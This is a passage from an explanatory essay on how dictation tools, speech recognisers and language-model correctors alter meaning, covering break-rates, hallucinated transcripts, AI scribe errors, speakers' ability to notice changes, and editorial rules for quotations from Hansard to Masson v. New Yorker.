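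Liu and colleagues also compare the models with people, who scored 97% across all the types of disfluency and background noise. The scores aren't directly comparable, because the people judged whether they could make out the meaning, while the models had to answer the questions. The researchers also inserted the repetitions at random and used a synthetic voice, which doesn't reproduce the patterns of real stuttering.

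A recogniser can also learn to record a stutter in detail. Altinok (2025), in *Smooth Operators*, trained a model to mark repetitions, stretched sounds and blocks in the transcript, with the time of each. For "Call S-S-Stella", it would write the intended words and note where the repetition occurred. The model identified the type of disfluency correctly more than 99% of the time, but this was again on synthetic speech, so it would probably do worse with real speakers.

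A format like this could support both a clean message and a verbatim record, and people who stutter have reasons to want each. The people Lea and colleagues surveyed wanted dictation to produce their intended words. Someone who says "I'll be there at s-s-seven" presumably wants their friend to read "I'll be there at seven."

Other projects deliberately keep the stutter in the text. *Our Collective Voices* (2025) describes a collection of verbatim transcripts of Mandarin speech from 72 people who stutter, created with StammerTalk, a community of Chinese speakers who stutter. The researchers hope the collection will help make disfluent speech seem normal, and software that always erases the stutter would work against that aim. A speech therapist and client might also need a verbatim record to follow changes over time.

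These preferences don't conflict because they apply to different uses. A dictation tool should write the intended words by default and let the speaker request a verbatim version of any recording.

Finding the intended words can be difficult, because fluent speakers also repeat themselves on purpose. "It's very, very urgent" is stronger than "It's very urgent". Numbers carry more risk. Wispr's Android page gives the example of "four four five cleaners" becoming "445 cleaners", which is right for most speakers. But someone who stutters might say "four" twice when trying to say "four five", meaning 45. The sound might help, since a stuttered "four" may be shorter or more tense than a deliberate one. A rewriter that has only the text can't tell an order for 445 cleaners from an order for 45.

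## What language models break when they correct transcripts

A language model can also damage a perfect transcript of plain, fluent speech. Many dictation tools have the model fix recognition errors while it tidies the text, and it sometimes changes a word that was already right, as in the earlier example of "loss of hair" becoming "loss of hearing". WER can miss this damage because the score still improves if the model repairs more words than it breaks.

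### Counting repairs and damage separately

Kudryavtsev and colleagues split any change in WER into three parts. They compare the transcript with a reference before and after correction, then count the words that went from wrong to right (repairs), the words that went from right to wrong (damage) and the change in the number of extra words (insertions):

WER before − WER after = (repairs − damage + insertions removed) / words in the reference

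A positive result means that the transcript improved. If the corrector adds more extra words than it removes, "insertions removed" is a negative number.

Suppose a 100-word dictation has eight wrong words and no extra ones, so its WER is 8%. A corrector repairs five of the wrong words but breaks three that were right. The improvement is (5 − 3 + 0) / 100, or two percentage points, and WER falls to 6%. A more cautious corrector that repaired two words and broke none would also reach 6%, even though the first corrector added three new errors.

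WER stays the same when a model replaces one wrong word with another. In one medical recording, the speaker said "oxiconazole", an antifungal, and the recogniser wrote "oxyconosol", which isn't a word. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, working only from the text, changed this to "oxycontin", an opioid painkiller. A doctor would probably query "oxyconosol" but might accept "oxycontin", so the correction made the error more dangerous.

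### How often correct transcripts break

Kudryavtsev and colleagues tested Gemini on three sets of recordings: 3,000 Russian sentences on scientific topics, read by a synthetic voice; 300 extracts from Russian audiobooks; and 300 English medical dictations. They excluded recordings with any missing output, which left 2,260, 270 and 284.

In the experiment, Gemini corrected its own transcripts of the recordings and transcripts from a separate recogniser. It corrected each set twice, once with the text alone and once with the recording as well. The table shows the break-rate, the percentage of error-free transcripts into which Gemini introduced errors.

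| Recordings | Own draft, text only | Own draft, with audio | Recogniser's transcript, text only | Recogniser's transcript, with audio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic Russian speech | 31.9 | 2.6 | 18.1 | 2.6 |
| Russian audiobooks | 16.3 | 1.0 | 4.0 | 3.0 |
| English medical dictation | 12.8 | 2.3 | 13.8 | 6.9 |

In the synthetic set, 79% of Gemini's drafts were already perfect. Text-only correction introduced errors into 31.9% of those, or about a quarter of all the drafts.

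On the medical recordings, the change in WER revealed little about how many perfect drafts each method broke. Correcting Gemini's drafts from the text alone introduced errors into about one in eight of the perfect ones, yet overall WER fell by 0.88 percentage points. When Gemini had the audio, it broke far fewer perfect drafts, but WER fell by almost the same amount, 0.79 points.

Spelling explains part of this. The medical drafts contained 182 extra words, and 77 of them were halves of terms written as one word in the reference, such as "post operative" for "postoperative". Text-only correction joined many of these, which improved its score without changing the meaning. Some of the "broken" transcripts may also have changed only in spelling, so the 12.8% break-rate may overstate how often correction changed the meaning of a correct transcript.

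The instructions also differed between the two conditions. With text only, Gemini was instructed to fix only likely recognition mistakes in the draft and leave anything doubtful alone. With audio, it was instructed to transcribe the recording again, using the draft as a hint. The text-only instructions were more cautious, so they probably don't explain the extra damage. But with audio, Gemini may have largely ignored the draft, and a fresh transcription would also have a low break-rate. The experiment therefore can't show how much of the difference came from the audio itself.

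Voxtral, an open model from Mistral, rarely edited its drafts, and giving it the audio did not consistently reduce damage. OpenAI's GPT Audio broke 21.3% and 31.4% of correct transcripts on two of the three sets, even with the recording. Gemini 2.5 Flash dates from 2025, and newer models may edit more carefully. The figures are evidence that a corrector can do a lot of unseen damage, but a developer would have to measure the break-rate of any particular model.

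### When correction does more harm than good

Whether correction helps overall depends on how many transcripts were wrong in the first place. Without the audio, Gemini improved 24% to 28% of the drafts that contained errors. Suppose a corrector improves 26% of faulty transcripts and breaks 13% of correct ones, which is close to Gemini's text-only performance on medical dictation. Out of 100 messages, 80 of them already correct, it would

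- break about 10 of the 80 correct messages
- improve about 5 of the 20 faulty ones.

At these rates, correction harms more messages than it helps when over two-thirds of them were already right. A careless corrector therefore does more harm as recognisers improve, because there are fewer errors to repair and more correct text to break. However, the calculation counts all changes equally, and repairing a wrong dose would outweigh several spacing changes.

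Correction was more successful in the West Frisian experiment. The recogniser got 13.5% of words wrong on a public test set, which left many errors to correct. *Can Large Language Models Reliably Correct Errors in Low-Resource ASR?* reports that GPT-5.1, given the recogniser's five best hypotheses, fixed 1,751 errors and introduced 422. The model might have seen the public sentences in training, so the researchers also recorded sentences that had never appeared online. On these, GPT-5.1 fixed 1,129 errors and introduced 222, improving 55% of the sentences and making 7.5% worse.

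That is a good result for a language with little training data, but the model still introduced about one error for every four or five it fixed. When it had to choose one of the five hypotheses, it made fewer sentences worse but also improved fewer. On the public test set, it then made fewer than 3% of sentences worse and improved 14%, compared with the 35% it improved when it could write its own version.

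### Why likely words replace rare ones

A text-only corrector has to decide whether an unusual phrase is a recognition error or what the speaker said. As with "Lauren" and "Laurent", the decision depends on how common the alternatives are and how often the recogniser confuses them.

Suppose "loss of hearing" is 20 times as common as "loss of hair" in medical notes. The recogniser always gets "hair" right, but writes "hair" for "hearing" 1% of the time. For every 100 patients who report loss of hair, 2,000 report loss of hearing, and the recogniser turns 20 of these into "loss of hair". The transcripts therefore contain "loss of hair" 120 times, and it is correct 100 times, so the corrector should leave it alone.

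Now suppose the corrector works as if the recogniser made this mistake 10% of the time, when the true rate is 1%. At 10%, there would be 200 misheard reports of hearing loss for every 100 real reports of hair loss, so the corrector would change "hair" to "hearing". At the true rate there are only 20 misheard reports for every 100 real ones, so the change would be wrong five times out of six. A text-only model usually can't tell how reliable the recogniser was on a particular word, and an instruction to correct errors may make it more likely to assume that there are some.

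Specialist vocabulary is especially vulnerable because much of it is rare. In the synthetic Russian set, Gemini's drafts contained 69.0% of the technical terms that annotators had marked, and text-only correction lowered that to 66.1%. Correction also nearly quadrupled the share of wrong characters, from 0.67% to 2.57%, but only roughly doubled the share of wrong words. Kudryavtsev and colleagues suggest that the model was replacing whole words instead of adjusting their spelling.

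Recognisers also make more mistakes on rare words. In an experiment with audiobook recordings, *Measuring the Verifier's Floor* (2026) found that one recogniser missed 1.5% of common words and 32.9% of very rare ones. Two others missed about 30% of the very rare words. But for 54% of all the words the first recogniser missed, at least one of the others got the word right from the same recording, so the sound was often clear enough to identify the word.

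One reason may be that recognisers predict many words largely from the surrounding speech. Sailor, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Local Acoustic Contribution in Speech LLMs via Word-Span Counterfactual Interventions*, tested this with six speech models and recordings of talks, meetings and audiobooks. They replaced words that a model had recognised correctly with silence and measured how far each word's probability fell. For 33% to 49% of single words, depending on the model, it fell by half or less. Most of these words still appeared when the models transcribed the altered recordings.

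Prediction usually helps, since all of these words were correct in the original transcripts. But a model could supply the expected word just as confidently when the speaker has said something unexpected. A low word error rate doesn't rule this out. Granite Speech 4.1 made the fewest errors of the six models, but 44% of its correct words depended only weakly on their own sound, the second-highest proportion. The models may have got some of the missing information from neighbouring sounds, so the experiment doesn't show that they relied on wording alone.

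Models that read printed pages make a similar mistake, and researchers can test them on perfectly clear input. In *Do VLMs Read or Rewrite?*, Lee, Ak and colleagues (2026) altered words in page images while keeping every letter legible, for example by printing "prbolem" for "problem". They then asked Qwen3-VL-4B, a small model that reads both images and text, to copy a single highlighted word. It restored the original spelling of 4.9% of the scrambled words, but never restored a word that had been replaced with random letters. An unusual word seems most likely to be changed when it closely resembles a familiar one, as "Laurent" resembles "Lauren" in speech.

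The researchers found that the model sometimes wrote the familiar word even though some of its layers gave more attention to the altered word than to the normal one, so it had not simply overlooked the misspelling. This behaviour isn't inevitable, though, because Gemini 3 Flash didn't restore any of the scrambled words in a separate test with whole pages.

### Text that nobody said

When a recording contains no speech, a model that has learned to produce likely sentences may produce one anyway. In the best-known study of this, *Careless Whisper*, Koenecke and colleagues ran 13,140 short interview recordings through OpenAI's Whisper twice in spring 2023. They looked for passages that differed, because invented text tended to change between runs. In one recording, the speaker said only "pick the bread and peanut butter". The first transcript added text about softened butter in a mixing bowl,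 and the second added text about something dipped in egg wash.

This method found invented text in the transcripts of 187 recordings, or 1.4% of the total. The true number was probably higher, because the method did not count inventions that came out the same both times. Of the transcripts with invented text, 38% contained material the researchers considered harmful, such as violence, made-up relationships or health conditions, and links to websites. When they tested the 187 recordings again in December 2023, after OpenAI had updated Whisper, only 12 still produced invented text.

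Services from Google, Amazon, Microsoft and two smaller companies invented nothing on the same 187 recordings, and Koenecke and colleagues concluded that the problem was then specific to OpenAI. That conclusion was too strong because they had chosen the recordings on which Whisper failed, and the other services might fail on recordings that weren't in the comparison.

Later work found the problem in other companies' models. In *HALAS*, Barański, Jasiński and colleagues (2026) asked paid annotators to mark any text that did not correspond to the sounds in 3,611 clips from earnings calls. Each of the seven recognisers they tested, four versions of Whisper and three models from Nvidia, invented text in at least 21% of the clips. The researchers had chosen clips on which the recognisers disagreed, so the rate for ordinary speech would be far lower.

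Many of the inventions were short, common phrases such as "thank you", "okay" and "yeah". An invented "yeah" at the start of a dictated reply could make the speaker appear to accept an invitation, even though it would look harmless in the transcript of a long call. Longer inventions also occurred. Even for the recognisers with the mildest inventions, a language model classified more than a quarter as seriously distorting the meaning.

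#### Tests with silence, noise and music

Test results on recordings without speech depend heavily on the recordings and on what counts as text. In the test by Wang and colleagues described earlier, Gemini 3.1 Pro produced text for 10.8% of the clips, and the worst model did so for 16.0%. Some of the clips were real sentences that the researchers reduced to 3% of their original amplitude and mixed with mild noise. Quieting a recording doesn't necessarily remove its words, so some of the text the researchers counted as invented may have been what the speaker said.

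*Whisper-Aware LLM* (2026) reports much higher rates. Four standard models produced text for 25% to 35% of the paper's noise recordings. A model the researchers trained to detect uncertain signals produced text for 4.5%, but they also assembled the test.

The highest figures are for Whisper. Zolkepli (2026) found in *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination* that Whisper large-v3 wrote words for 61.9% of silent clips, 97.0% of music clips and 89.9% of clips with other non-speech sounds. Counting a lone full stop as text raises all three figures to 100%. *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection* (2026) cites an earlier test in which the same model produced text for only 40.3% of non-speech recordings. Whisper large-v3 is no longer among the most accurate recognisers, but people still download it about 4.6 million times a month.

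According to Zolkepli, this happens because the part of Whisper that writes the text is itself a language model. With little or no speech to guide it, it falls back on wording common in its training data. An app can reduce the problem by checking for speech before it runs the recogniser, but a recording that contains speech can still include silence if the speaker pauses to think.

A low rate of invented text isn't enough to show that a recogniser is reliable, because a model that wrote nothing would score perfectly. Zolkepli also tested a version of Whisper that other developers had adapted for Malay and trained on non-speech sounds. It wrote words for only 16.7% of the silent clips, but it recovered just 41.1% of short phrases that the recordings contained, compared with 69.8% for the original. In dictation, that could mean losing a real "thank you" or "okay".

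### Errors in rewritten lectures

A text-only rewriter can pass on the recogniser's errors and add its own. *AI_LectureNote* (Lee, Chang and colleagues, 2026), a small study of Korean medical lectures, separates these two kinds of error.

The lecturers spoke Korean but used many English medical terms, which speech recognisers often wrote in Korean letters. As students, the researchers had built AI_LectureNote, which used a language model to tidy the transcripts and restore the English spellings. They tested it on four of their own lectures, about 43 minutes of speech in total, using transcripts from two OpenAI recognisers.

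The rewriting made the transcripts easier to study from. The average share of medical terms written in English letters rose from 39% to 71% with the older recogniser, Whisper, and from 26% to 65% with the newer one, GPT-4o Transcribe. But the meaning had changed in 34 of 282 sentences in the rewritten Whisper transcripts and 36 in the rewritten GPT-4o Transcribe ones, or about one sentence in eight. Some of these errors came from the recognisers, but the researchers didn't do the same count for the original transcripts, so it's unclear how many.

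They checked every version for words that give a statement its direction, such as "increase" or "decrease". The lectures had 101 sentences with such words.

| Transcript | Wrong direction | Direction left out | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whisper | 7 | 0 | 7 |
| Whisper, rewritten | 8 | 3 | 11 |
| GPT-4o Transcribe | 11 | 0 | 11 |
| GPT-4o Transcribe, rewritten | 9 | 4 | 13 |

The total rose after rewriting in both cases, mainly because the language model left words out. The number of reversed statements rose by one for Whisper and fell by two for GPT-4o Transcribe, so the study doesn't show that rewriting increases reversals overall.

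The study does show that rewriting can reverse the meaning of individual statements. Both rewritten versions reversed several statements that both recognisers had transcribed correctly. In one example, preventing hypokalaemia (too little potassium in the blood) became preventing hyperkalaemia (too much). The two words differ by only a couple of letters and both fit the sentence, so a student revising from the transcript could easily learn the opposite of what the lecturer said. The model also added ibuprofen to a discussion of drugs that damage hearing, although the lecturer hadn't mentioned it.

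Some errors came from the recogniser. It turned "lymphocyte", a type of white blood cell, into "lipocyte", a fat cell, and the rewriter kept the mistake. The rewriter did fix other errors, such as one in a lecture on anthrax where the recogniser had put "annihilation" instead of "inhalation".

The rates are weak evidence. One of the developers labelled all the errors alone, and most of the statements with the wrong direction came from a single lecture on diuretics. The researchers also used an older tool without changing it. It rewrote freely, so the results may not apply to a rewriter that can only replace terms from a fixed list.

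## Whether speakers notice a changed meaning

Most dictation tools show the speaker the finished text before anyone else reads it. A developer can therefore argue that silent cleanup is safe because the speaker will see and fix any mistake, such as "hair" changed to "hearing" or a dropped "maybe". Wispr Flow's advice to read the text before sending it also relies on speakers catching these mistakes.

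For this to work, the speaker has to read the text, notice that the meaning has changed and correct it before sending the message. Noticing is probably the hardest step, because people usually check a dictated message against their memory of what they said rather than the recording. The best evidence on how well this works comes from medicine, where doctors dictate notes and sign the final version.

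### Doctors checking dictated notes

*Analysis of Errors in Dictated Clinical Documents Assisted by Speech Recognition Software* (Zhou, Blackley and colleagues, 2018) examined 217 notes that doctors at two American healthcare organisations dictated in 2016. Speech recognition software produced the first version of each note, a professional transcriptionist edited it, and the doctor reviewed and signed the edited version. The researchers compared all three versions with their own careful transcript of the recording. They called an error clinically significant if it could plausibly change how someone interpreted the note.

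| Version | Errors per 100 words | Notes with any error | Clinically significant errors | Share of all errors | Notes with a clinically significant error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recogniser's output | 7.4 | 209 | 468 | 5.7% | 138 |
| After the transcriptionist | 0.4 | 129 | 41 | 8.9% | 32 |
| Signed by the doctor | 0.3 | 92 | 21 | 6.4% | 17 |

The first row is out of date, but the last step is still informative. Doctors cut total errors by 29% and clinically significant errors by about half, from 41 to 21. They were better at catching the significant errors, but about one signed note in 13 still contained one.

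In one note, the doctor prescribed the opioid oxycodone every four hours "PRN", meaning "as needed". The recogniser dropped "PRN", and neither the transcriptionist nor the doctor put it back. The signed note therefore contained a normal-looking instruction to take the opioid every four hours, whether or not the patient was in pain.

Doctors' success at removing minor errors varied by type of note. Their review cut the total by 59% in office notes, but by only 16% in discharge summaries and 19% in surgical reports. Clinically significant errors fell by roughly half in all three, although the numbers are small.

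Two features of the study make it hard to apply these rates to dictation tools. Half of the notes went unsigned for about 23 hours or more, so many doctors were probably relying on a day-old memory. Someone who reads a message seconds after dictating it should do better. But the doctors were also reading text that a professional had already edited, while a person using a dictation app has to catch all of the software's errors alone.

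### Notes written by AI scribes

Many clinicians now use AI scribes, which listen to a consultation and draft the note. A scribe rewrites far more than a dictation tool does, since it has to turn a conversation into a document. As with dictation, the usual safeguard is that the clinician reads the draft before signing it.

Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *One note in three*, ran 142 consultations through three commercial scribes and compared the resulting 565 notes with the transcripts. Some consultations were recordings, including ones with actors as patients, and the researchers wrote 40 themselves. A language model searched the notes for possible errors. Two models then checked the more important candidates, under instructions to reject any that they could defensibly reject. By this strict standard, 31.3% of notes contained at least one error. These are some of them:

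| What happened in the consultation | What the note recorded |
|---|---|
| A telephone call, with no examination | Examination findings, as if the clinician had observed them |
| The clinician suggested a thumb splint, then immediately changed it to a wrist brace | The thumb splint as fitted |
| The clinician offered a choice of two antibiotics | Prescriptions for both |
| The patient's grandmother had had cancer | Cancer in the patient's mother |
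| The patient's answer about allergies was inaudible | An allergy to aspirin |

The splint example is the kind of self-correction that dictation tools also have to handle. It came from a single consultation, but two of the three products got it wrong. The invented allergy could have been more serious, because the patient had chest pain and might have needed aspirin.

The reported error rate depends heavily on how strictly the checkers judge. When Fox and colleagues reviewed a sample of the notes under different standards, the share with an error ranged from 28% to 97%. Two clinicians checked 33 confirmed errors between them and upheld all but one, which supports the strict count. They also judged the rejected candidates mixed in with the confirmed errors to be genuine errors, so the strict count may be too low, or the clinicians may have tended to agree with anything the software flagged.

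The scribes also had no access to patient records, which might have supplied a missing name or date. Excluding the invented identities and dates lowers the rate to 24.8%.

Omissions made up 23% of the confirmed errors in Fox and colleagues' study, but between 54% and 86% in four earlier audits. *Evaluating the Usability, Technical Performance, and Accuracy of Artificial Intelligence Scribes* (2025) found omissions in the output of all six products it compared, even though it rated every product's notes "good" or "excellent". Readers can easily miss an omission because there is no wrong word on the page for them to notice.

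#### What the clinicians caught

An audit of drafts can't show how many errors reach the patient's record. Fox and colleagues say they did not measure which errors a signing clinician would catch. Studies of scribes in real clinics come closer, but they rely mostly on clinicians' own reports.

In *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* (Taylor et al., 2026), physicians rated 356 of their own AI-drafted notes. They reported accidental omissions in 18% of the notes, invented content in 11.5% and material that didn't belong in 9.3%. In 2.5%, they found an error that could have caused serious harm if left uncorrected. Physicians therefore notice many changes, including dangerous ones. But the ratings include only the errors they noticed, and being surveyed about errors may have made them read more carefully than usual.

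Across the wider pilot, physicians typically changed about 9% of the words in a draft and left 15% of notes unedited. Some of those notes may have needed no changes, so the figure doesn't show that anyone signed without reading.

In interviews for *Clinicians’ rationale for editing ambient AI–drafted clinical notes* (2026), clinicians described correcting statements that the software had attributed to the wrong person. One draft recorded a spouse's transplant as the patient's. Another included a discussion of chemotherapy that took place when a nurse came in about someone else. The clinicians knew their patients well enough to spot these mistakes, but they couldn't report any they missed.

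The same difficulty affects *Ambient AI Scribe Implementation in an Ambulatory Setting* (2026), in which clinicians considered a scribe safe as long as someone reviewed each note before submitting it. The safety data came from clinicians auditing their own notes, and a clinician who missed an error when signing a note could easily miss it again in the audit. A better test would compare signed notes with recordings, as Zhou and colleagues did.

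### Why fluent errors are harder to see

People miss errors in transcripts even when finding them is their job. Two of Zhou and colleagues' annotators independently marked the errors in the same 33 notes, and each missed about 22% of the errors the other had found. Most of the errors that only one annotator found were minor changes to ordinary words, but about a fifth involved clinical information.

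Professional transcribers leave errors behind too. *Exploring Methods for the Automatic Detection of Errors in Manual Transcription* (2019) reports that when researchers listened again to recordings of 11,903 Mandarin sentences that skilled transcribers had already edited by hand, they found errors in 15.2% of the sentences. *Disfluencies and Human Speech Transcription Errors* (2019) cites work on telephone conversations in which an extra checking pass improved the average error rate by only 5% to 20%. Initial care made a bigger difference, as quick transcription had an error rate of 9.6%, about twice that of very careful transcription.

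These were other people's words. A speaker knows what they meant, which should help, but they are also likely to be in a hurry.

A reader can find an error because the text makes no sense or because it doesn't match what the speaker said. Noticing nonsense is nearly automatic. In one of Zhou and colleagues' examples, "serial high resolution anoscopy" became "cereal high resolution anoscopy", and most readers would stop at "cereal". Noticing a mismatch takes more effort, because the reader has to recall the original and compare it with a sentence that already seems fine. A reader could catch the missing "PRN" only by making that comparison.

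Zhou and colleagues' figures offer some support for this explanation. Missing words made up 35% of errors in the recogniser's output and 41% in the signed notes, as we would expect if omissions are harder to see. The share of errors they labelled "nonsense", meaning words very different from what the doctor said, fell from 7.0% to 3.7%, which also fits. But not all of these errors look garbled. In one, "follow up in 3 to 5 d" became "neck veins are evaluated", which is a normal phrase in a medical note.

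If fluent errors are harder to notice, cleanup can make checking less effective even when it makes the text more accurate overall. A rewriter that smooths sentences removes the oddities, such as the non-word "oxyconosol", that would have warned the speaker. *From Clinical Encounter to Draft Documentation* (2026), a review of how AI scribes work, raises the same concern about notes that read as if a clinician wrote them. It adds that a scribe can record a clinician's question as something the patient reported, in a sentence that still reads naturally.

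### Checking your own words

Few studies directly test whether people notice when a tool changes the meaning of something they have just said. Some users do notice changes, such as the Wispr Flow user who complained that AI replaced carefully chosen words, but people can complain only about changes they have noticed. By contrast, Medical Economics (2026) mentions anecdotal reports of clinicians who don't recognise their own AI-written notes.

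Evidence is scarce partly because good recognisers make too few mistakes to study easily. In *Using Confidence Scores to Improve Eyes-free Detection of Speech Recognition Errors* (2024), people spoke phrases and then listened for errors in a spoken version of the transcript. The researchers studied natural errors, and afterwards recommended longer sessions, added noise or occasionally presenting the recogniser's second choice to produce enough errors to compare. Other experiments give people someone else's speech to correct. In *Evaluating ASR Confidence Scores for Automated Error Detection in User-Assisted Correction Interfaces* (2025), participants corrected German transcripts with about six errors per 100 words, in an editor that highlighted each word as it was spoken. Someone checking a dictated chat message gets much less help and has much less reason to expect an error.

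Speakers may catch a missing "not" more easily than a missing hedge. According to fuzzy-trace theory, which the language-model study *Misinformation Without Triggers* (2026) summarises, people remember the gist of something for longer than its exact details. Someone who rereads a dictated email an hour later probably remembers that they turned down an invoice, but may not remember whether they said "I can't pay" or "I don't think I can pay".

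#### The experiment with a stop sign

An inaccurate text may also change what people remember. In *AI-Enabled Human Memory Manipulation*, Sim, Eiger and Kohno (2026) showed people a video of a car hitting a pedestrian, later gave them an AI-generated summary that was either accurate or misleading, and then tested their memory of the video.

SmarterArticles' *AI Summaries Rewrite Memory* (2026) describes the design in more detail. The study used two nearly identical animated clips, one with a stop sign at the junction and one with a yield sign. Participants watched one clip, and 24 to 48 hours later they read a summary and answered 12 two-choice questions. The researchers made the misleading summaries by editing AI-written text to name the wrong sign. The analysis included 328 people.

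Of the participants who read an accurate summary, 83.6% correctly identified the sign in the video, compared with 44.8% of those who read a misleading one. The other 55.2% of that second group chose the sign they had read about. Across all participants, 96.6% correctly remembered whether it was day or night, so they hadn't forgotten the whole video.

The 83.6% may include people who had forgotten the sign and took the right answer from the summary, so it doesn't show how many remembered the sign unaided. The gap between the groups is therefore best read as a measure of how much the summary influenced people's answers, not how many had a clear memory that the summary replaced.

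Neuroscience News' *Flawed AI Summaries Distort Eyewitness Memory* (2026) reports that people were just as likely to accept the error when told that an AI had written the summary as when told that a person had. People who trusted AI less, or knew more about it, did no better. A general notice that "AI can make mistakes" may therefore do little to help speakers catch a particular mistake.

The result doesn't transfer neatly to dictation, for several reasons:

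- Participants watched an event, whereas a speaker chooses the words and knows what they are for.
- The sign was a background detail. Someone ordering 15 chairs has a reason to remember the number.
- A day or two passed before participants saw the summary, but dictated text usually appears within seconds.
- The researchers tested people's memory of the video and did not ask them to find mistakes in the summary.

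Timing may matter most. A 1978 study of the same effect by Loftus, Miller and Burns, which SmarterArticles also describes, found that misleading information distorted memory more when people received it just before the memory test than straight after the event. A speaker who reads a message immediately after dictating it should therefore be relatively well placed to reject a wrong word.

The experiment is more relevant to text that people read later. A doctor who signs a note the next day is in much the same position as the participants. So is someone who dictates a summary of a phone call, skims it, and opens it again a week later to check what they agreed to. If the tool has changed "I might be able to do it" to "I can do it", the speaker may come to remember making a firm promise.

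### When mistakes are cheap to correct

A defender of silent cleanup can reply that most dictated messages, unlike medical notes, are short, and that the speaker reads them right away and can fix a word in a few seconds. Confirming every doubtful word would take longer than fixing the occasional mistake.

This is a good argument for many everyday messages. "Tell Lauren I'm not paying the $25" has only seven words, and a speaker who meant Laurent is likely to spot the wrong name. If they miss it, the recipient may know who they meant or can ask. Mistakes in most chats also matter little, as in a message about leaving early for coffee.

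An error is easy to correct only if someone notices it in time. Suppose a tool changes the meaning of one message in 50, and the speaker catches three-quarters of those changes. Someone who dictates 50 messages a day would send a changed message about every four days. If the message gives a friend the wrong café, a second message fixes the problem, but a speaker whose order for 15 chairs became an order for 50 may find out only when the chairs arrive.

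Some speakers also find corrections much harder to make. *VoiceAlign* cites an older study in which people who edited by voice spent 66% of their time correcting errors, partly because the software typed their navigation commands as text. Tools have improved since then, but fixing a word still takes more work for someone who can't easily use a keyboard than for someone who can tap the word and retype it. A person who dictates while walking and says "press enter" to send the message may not read it at all.

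## Quotation, attribution and the official record

Once someone sends a dictated text, other people can quote it. Suppose a shop manager dictates "I guess we could maybe look at a refund" in an email to a customer, and the tool writes "We can offer a refund." If the customer quotes the email back to the shop, the quotation will be accurate, but the manager never made that offer.

Dictation and transcription tools can attribute the wrong words to someone in three ways:

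| Problem | What someone said | What the text says |
|---|---|---|
| The speaker sends words they didn't choose | I guess we could maybe look at a refund. | We can offer a refund. |
| A third person's words change | Tell Sam she said she might come. | Sam, she said she'll come. |
| Words go to the wrong person | Rosa, in a meeting: I'll pay for it. | Sara: I'll pay for it. |

The manager could at least have read the email before sending it. The woman mentioned in the message to Sam never sees the text, and the speaker is now passing on a promise she didn't make. In the meeting example, Sara may not find out about the mistake until someone asks her for the money.

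Quotation marks, like other punctuation, usually go unspoken, so reported speech can be ambiguous too. "Priya said I can cover Thursday" has two readings:

- Priya said, "I can cover Thursday." (Priya will work.)
- Priya said that I can cover Thursday. (The speaker will work.)

People often signal a quotation with a pause or a change of voice, which is lost when an assistant receives only the text. If the assistant adds quotation marks, it presents the words as the quoted person's exact words, which the speaker may not remember.

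### What human editors may change

Editors faced these problems long before software did, and their rules differ according to what the record is for.

US federal courts require a verbatim record of what people say, but the federal judiciary's transcript rules let court reporters leave out "um", stutters and false starts unless omitting them could change the meaning. Reporters must keep bad grammar, misstatements and changes of thought.

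Hansard, the official report of debates in the UK Parliament, allows more editing. In Hansard (1984), the Speaker quoted the rule from Erskine May, the standard guide to parliamentary procedure. Reporters omit repetitions and redundancies and correct obvious mistakes, but they leave out nothing that "adds to the meaning of the speech or illustrates the argument". UK Parliament's *History of Hansard* says they should also preserve a member's speaking style. Members can also ask for corrections. Under a 1914 ruling that the Speaker repeated in Hansard (1944), the editor may accept changes to grammar, redundancies or incorrect dates, but not to the general sense of the speech.

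Australia's parliamentary reporters follow different standards for chamber speeches and committee evidence. The *Hansard Mission Statement* allows them to make minimal changes to chamber speeches to clarify confusing passages, with a stricter approach for politically sensitive subjects. In committees, they should generally keep witnesses' exact words, even when these are confusing or ungrammatical.

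The Associated Press, a news agency, tells its journalists never to alter quotations, even to correct grammar. If a quotation is too muddled to use, they should paraphrase it without quotation marks.

Suppose someone says "Um, we was told it might take thirty, no, twenty five days." Applying each set of rules would probably give these results:

| Record | Text |
|---|---|
| US court transcript | We was told it might take 30, no, 25 days. |
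| Hansard | We were told that it might take 25 days. |
| News agency paraphrase | The speaker had heard that it might take 25 days. |

In court, lawyers may argue over a witness's exact wording, and appeal judges who weren't at the trial rely on the transcript. Hansard's readers mostly want to follow a member's argument, and a corrected "was" doesn't make that harder. Newspaper readers usually can't check the recording, so quotation marks are their only sign of which words came from the speaker. All three versions keep "might", because dropping it would change what the speaker claimed.

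An editor who keeps an apparent mistake can mark it with "[sic]" to show that it was in the original. But the mark draws attention to the slip and can seem mocking, and it would look absurd in someone's own email. A dictation tool can instead keep the words and flag them in a way that only the speaker sees.

Everyday dictation is closest to Hansard, since the reader wants the message without the stumbles. But a Hansard reporter follows a published rule, and a member can challenge the result. An MP who complained in Hansard (1971) about possible falsification of the record asked for the notes showing any changes to be kept for a couple of weeks. A dictation tool that discards the original transcript makes such a check impossible.

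### Masson v. New Yorker Magazine

A 1991 libel case tested how far a writer may alter words inside quotation marks. The journalist Janet Malcolm had interviewed the psychoanalyst Jeffrey Masson for an article in *The New Yorker*. Masson sued over six passages that didn't match the more than 40 hours of taped interviews. Malcolm replied that she had not taped some conversations and had notes of those instead. The US Supreme Court had to decide only whether a jury should hear the case, so for most purposes it assumed that Masson was right about the facts.

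| Published version | Closest version on tape | Could a jury find a material difference? |
|---|---|---|
| Senior colleagues treated Masson like "an intellectual gigolo" | Masson was "much too junior" for them to be seen with | Yes |
| Masson wanted Freud's house to be a place of "sex, women, fun" | Its library was "priceless"; elsewhere, Masson talked of "great parties" there | Yes, though this was closer |
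| Masson chose a middle name because "it sounded better" | Masson "just liked it" | No |
| Masson didn't know why a paper ended by calling psychoanalysis sterile | Masson put it in because "it was true" | Yes |
| Other analysts would call Masson the greatest analyst after Freud | No other analyst held Masson's position | Yes |
| Masson refused to keep quiet because it was "the honorable thing" | Masson also refused a chance to save face and perhaps get the job back | Yes |

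The last passage is the most relevant to cleanup, because Malcolm changed its meaning mainly by cutting words. Her version leaves out the other inducements, so Masson seems to be rejecting honour itself.

As a public figure, Masson had to show that Malcolm published a falsehood knowingly or recklessly, so the Court had to decide when an altered quotation is false. Masson argued that any deliberate change beyond grammar or syntax should make a quotation false. The Court of Appeals had protected any quotation that was a "rational interpretation" of what the person said. The Supreme Court rejected both tests and held that a deliberate change makes a quotation false only if it results in a "material change in the meaning".

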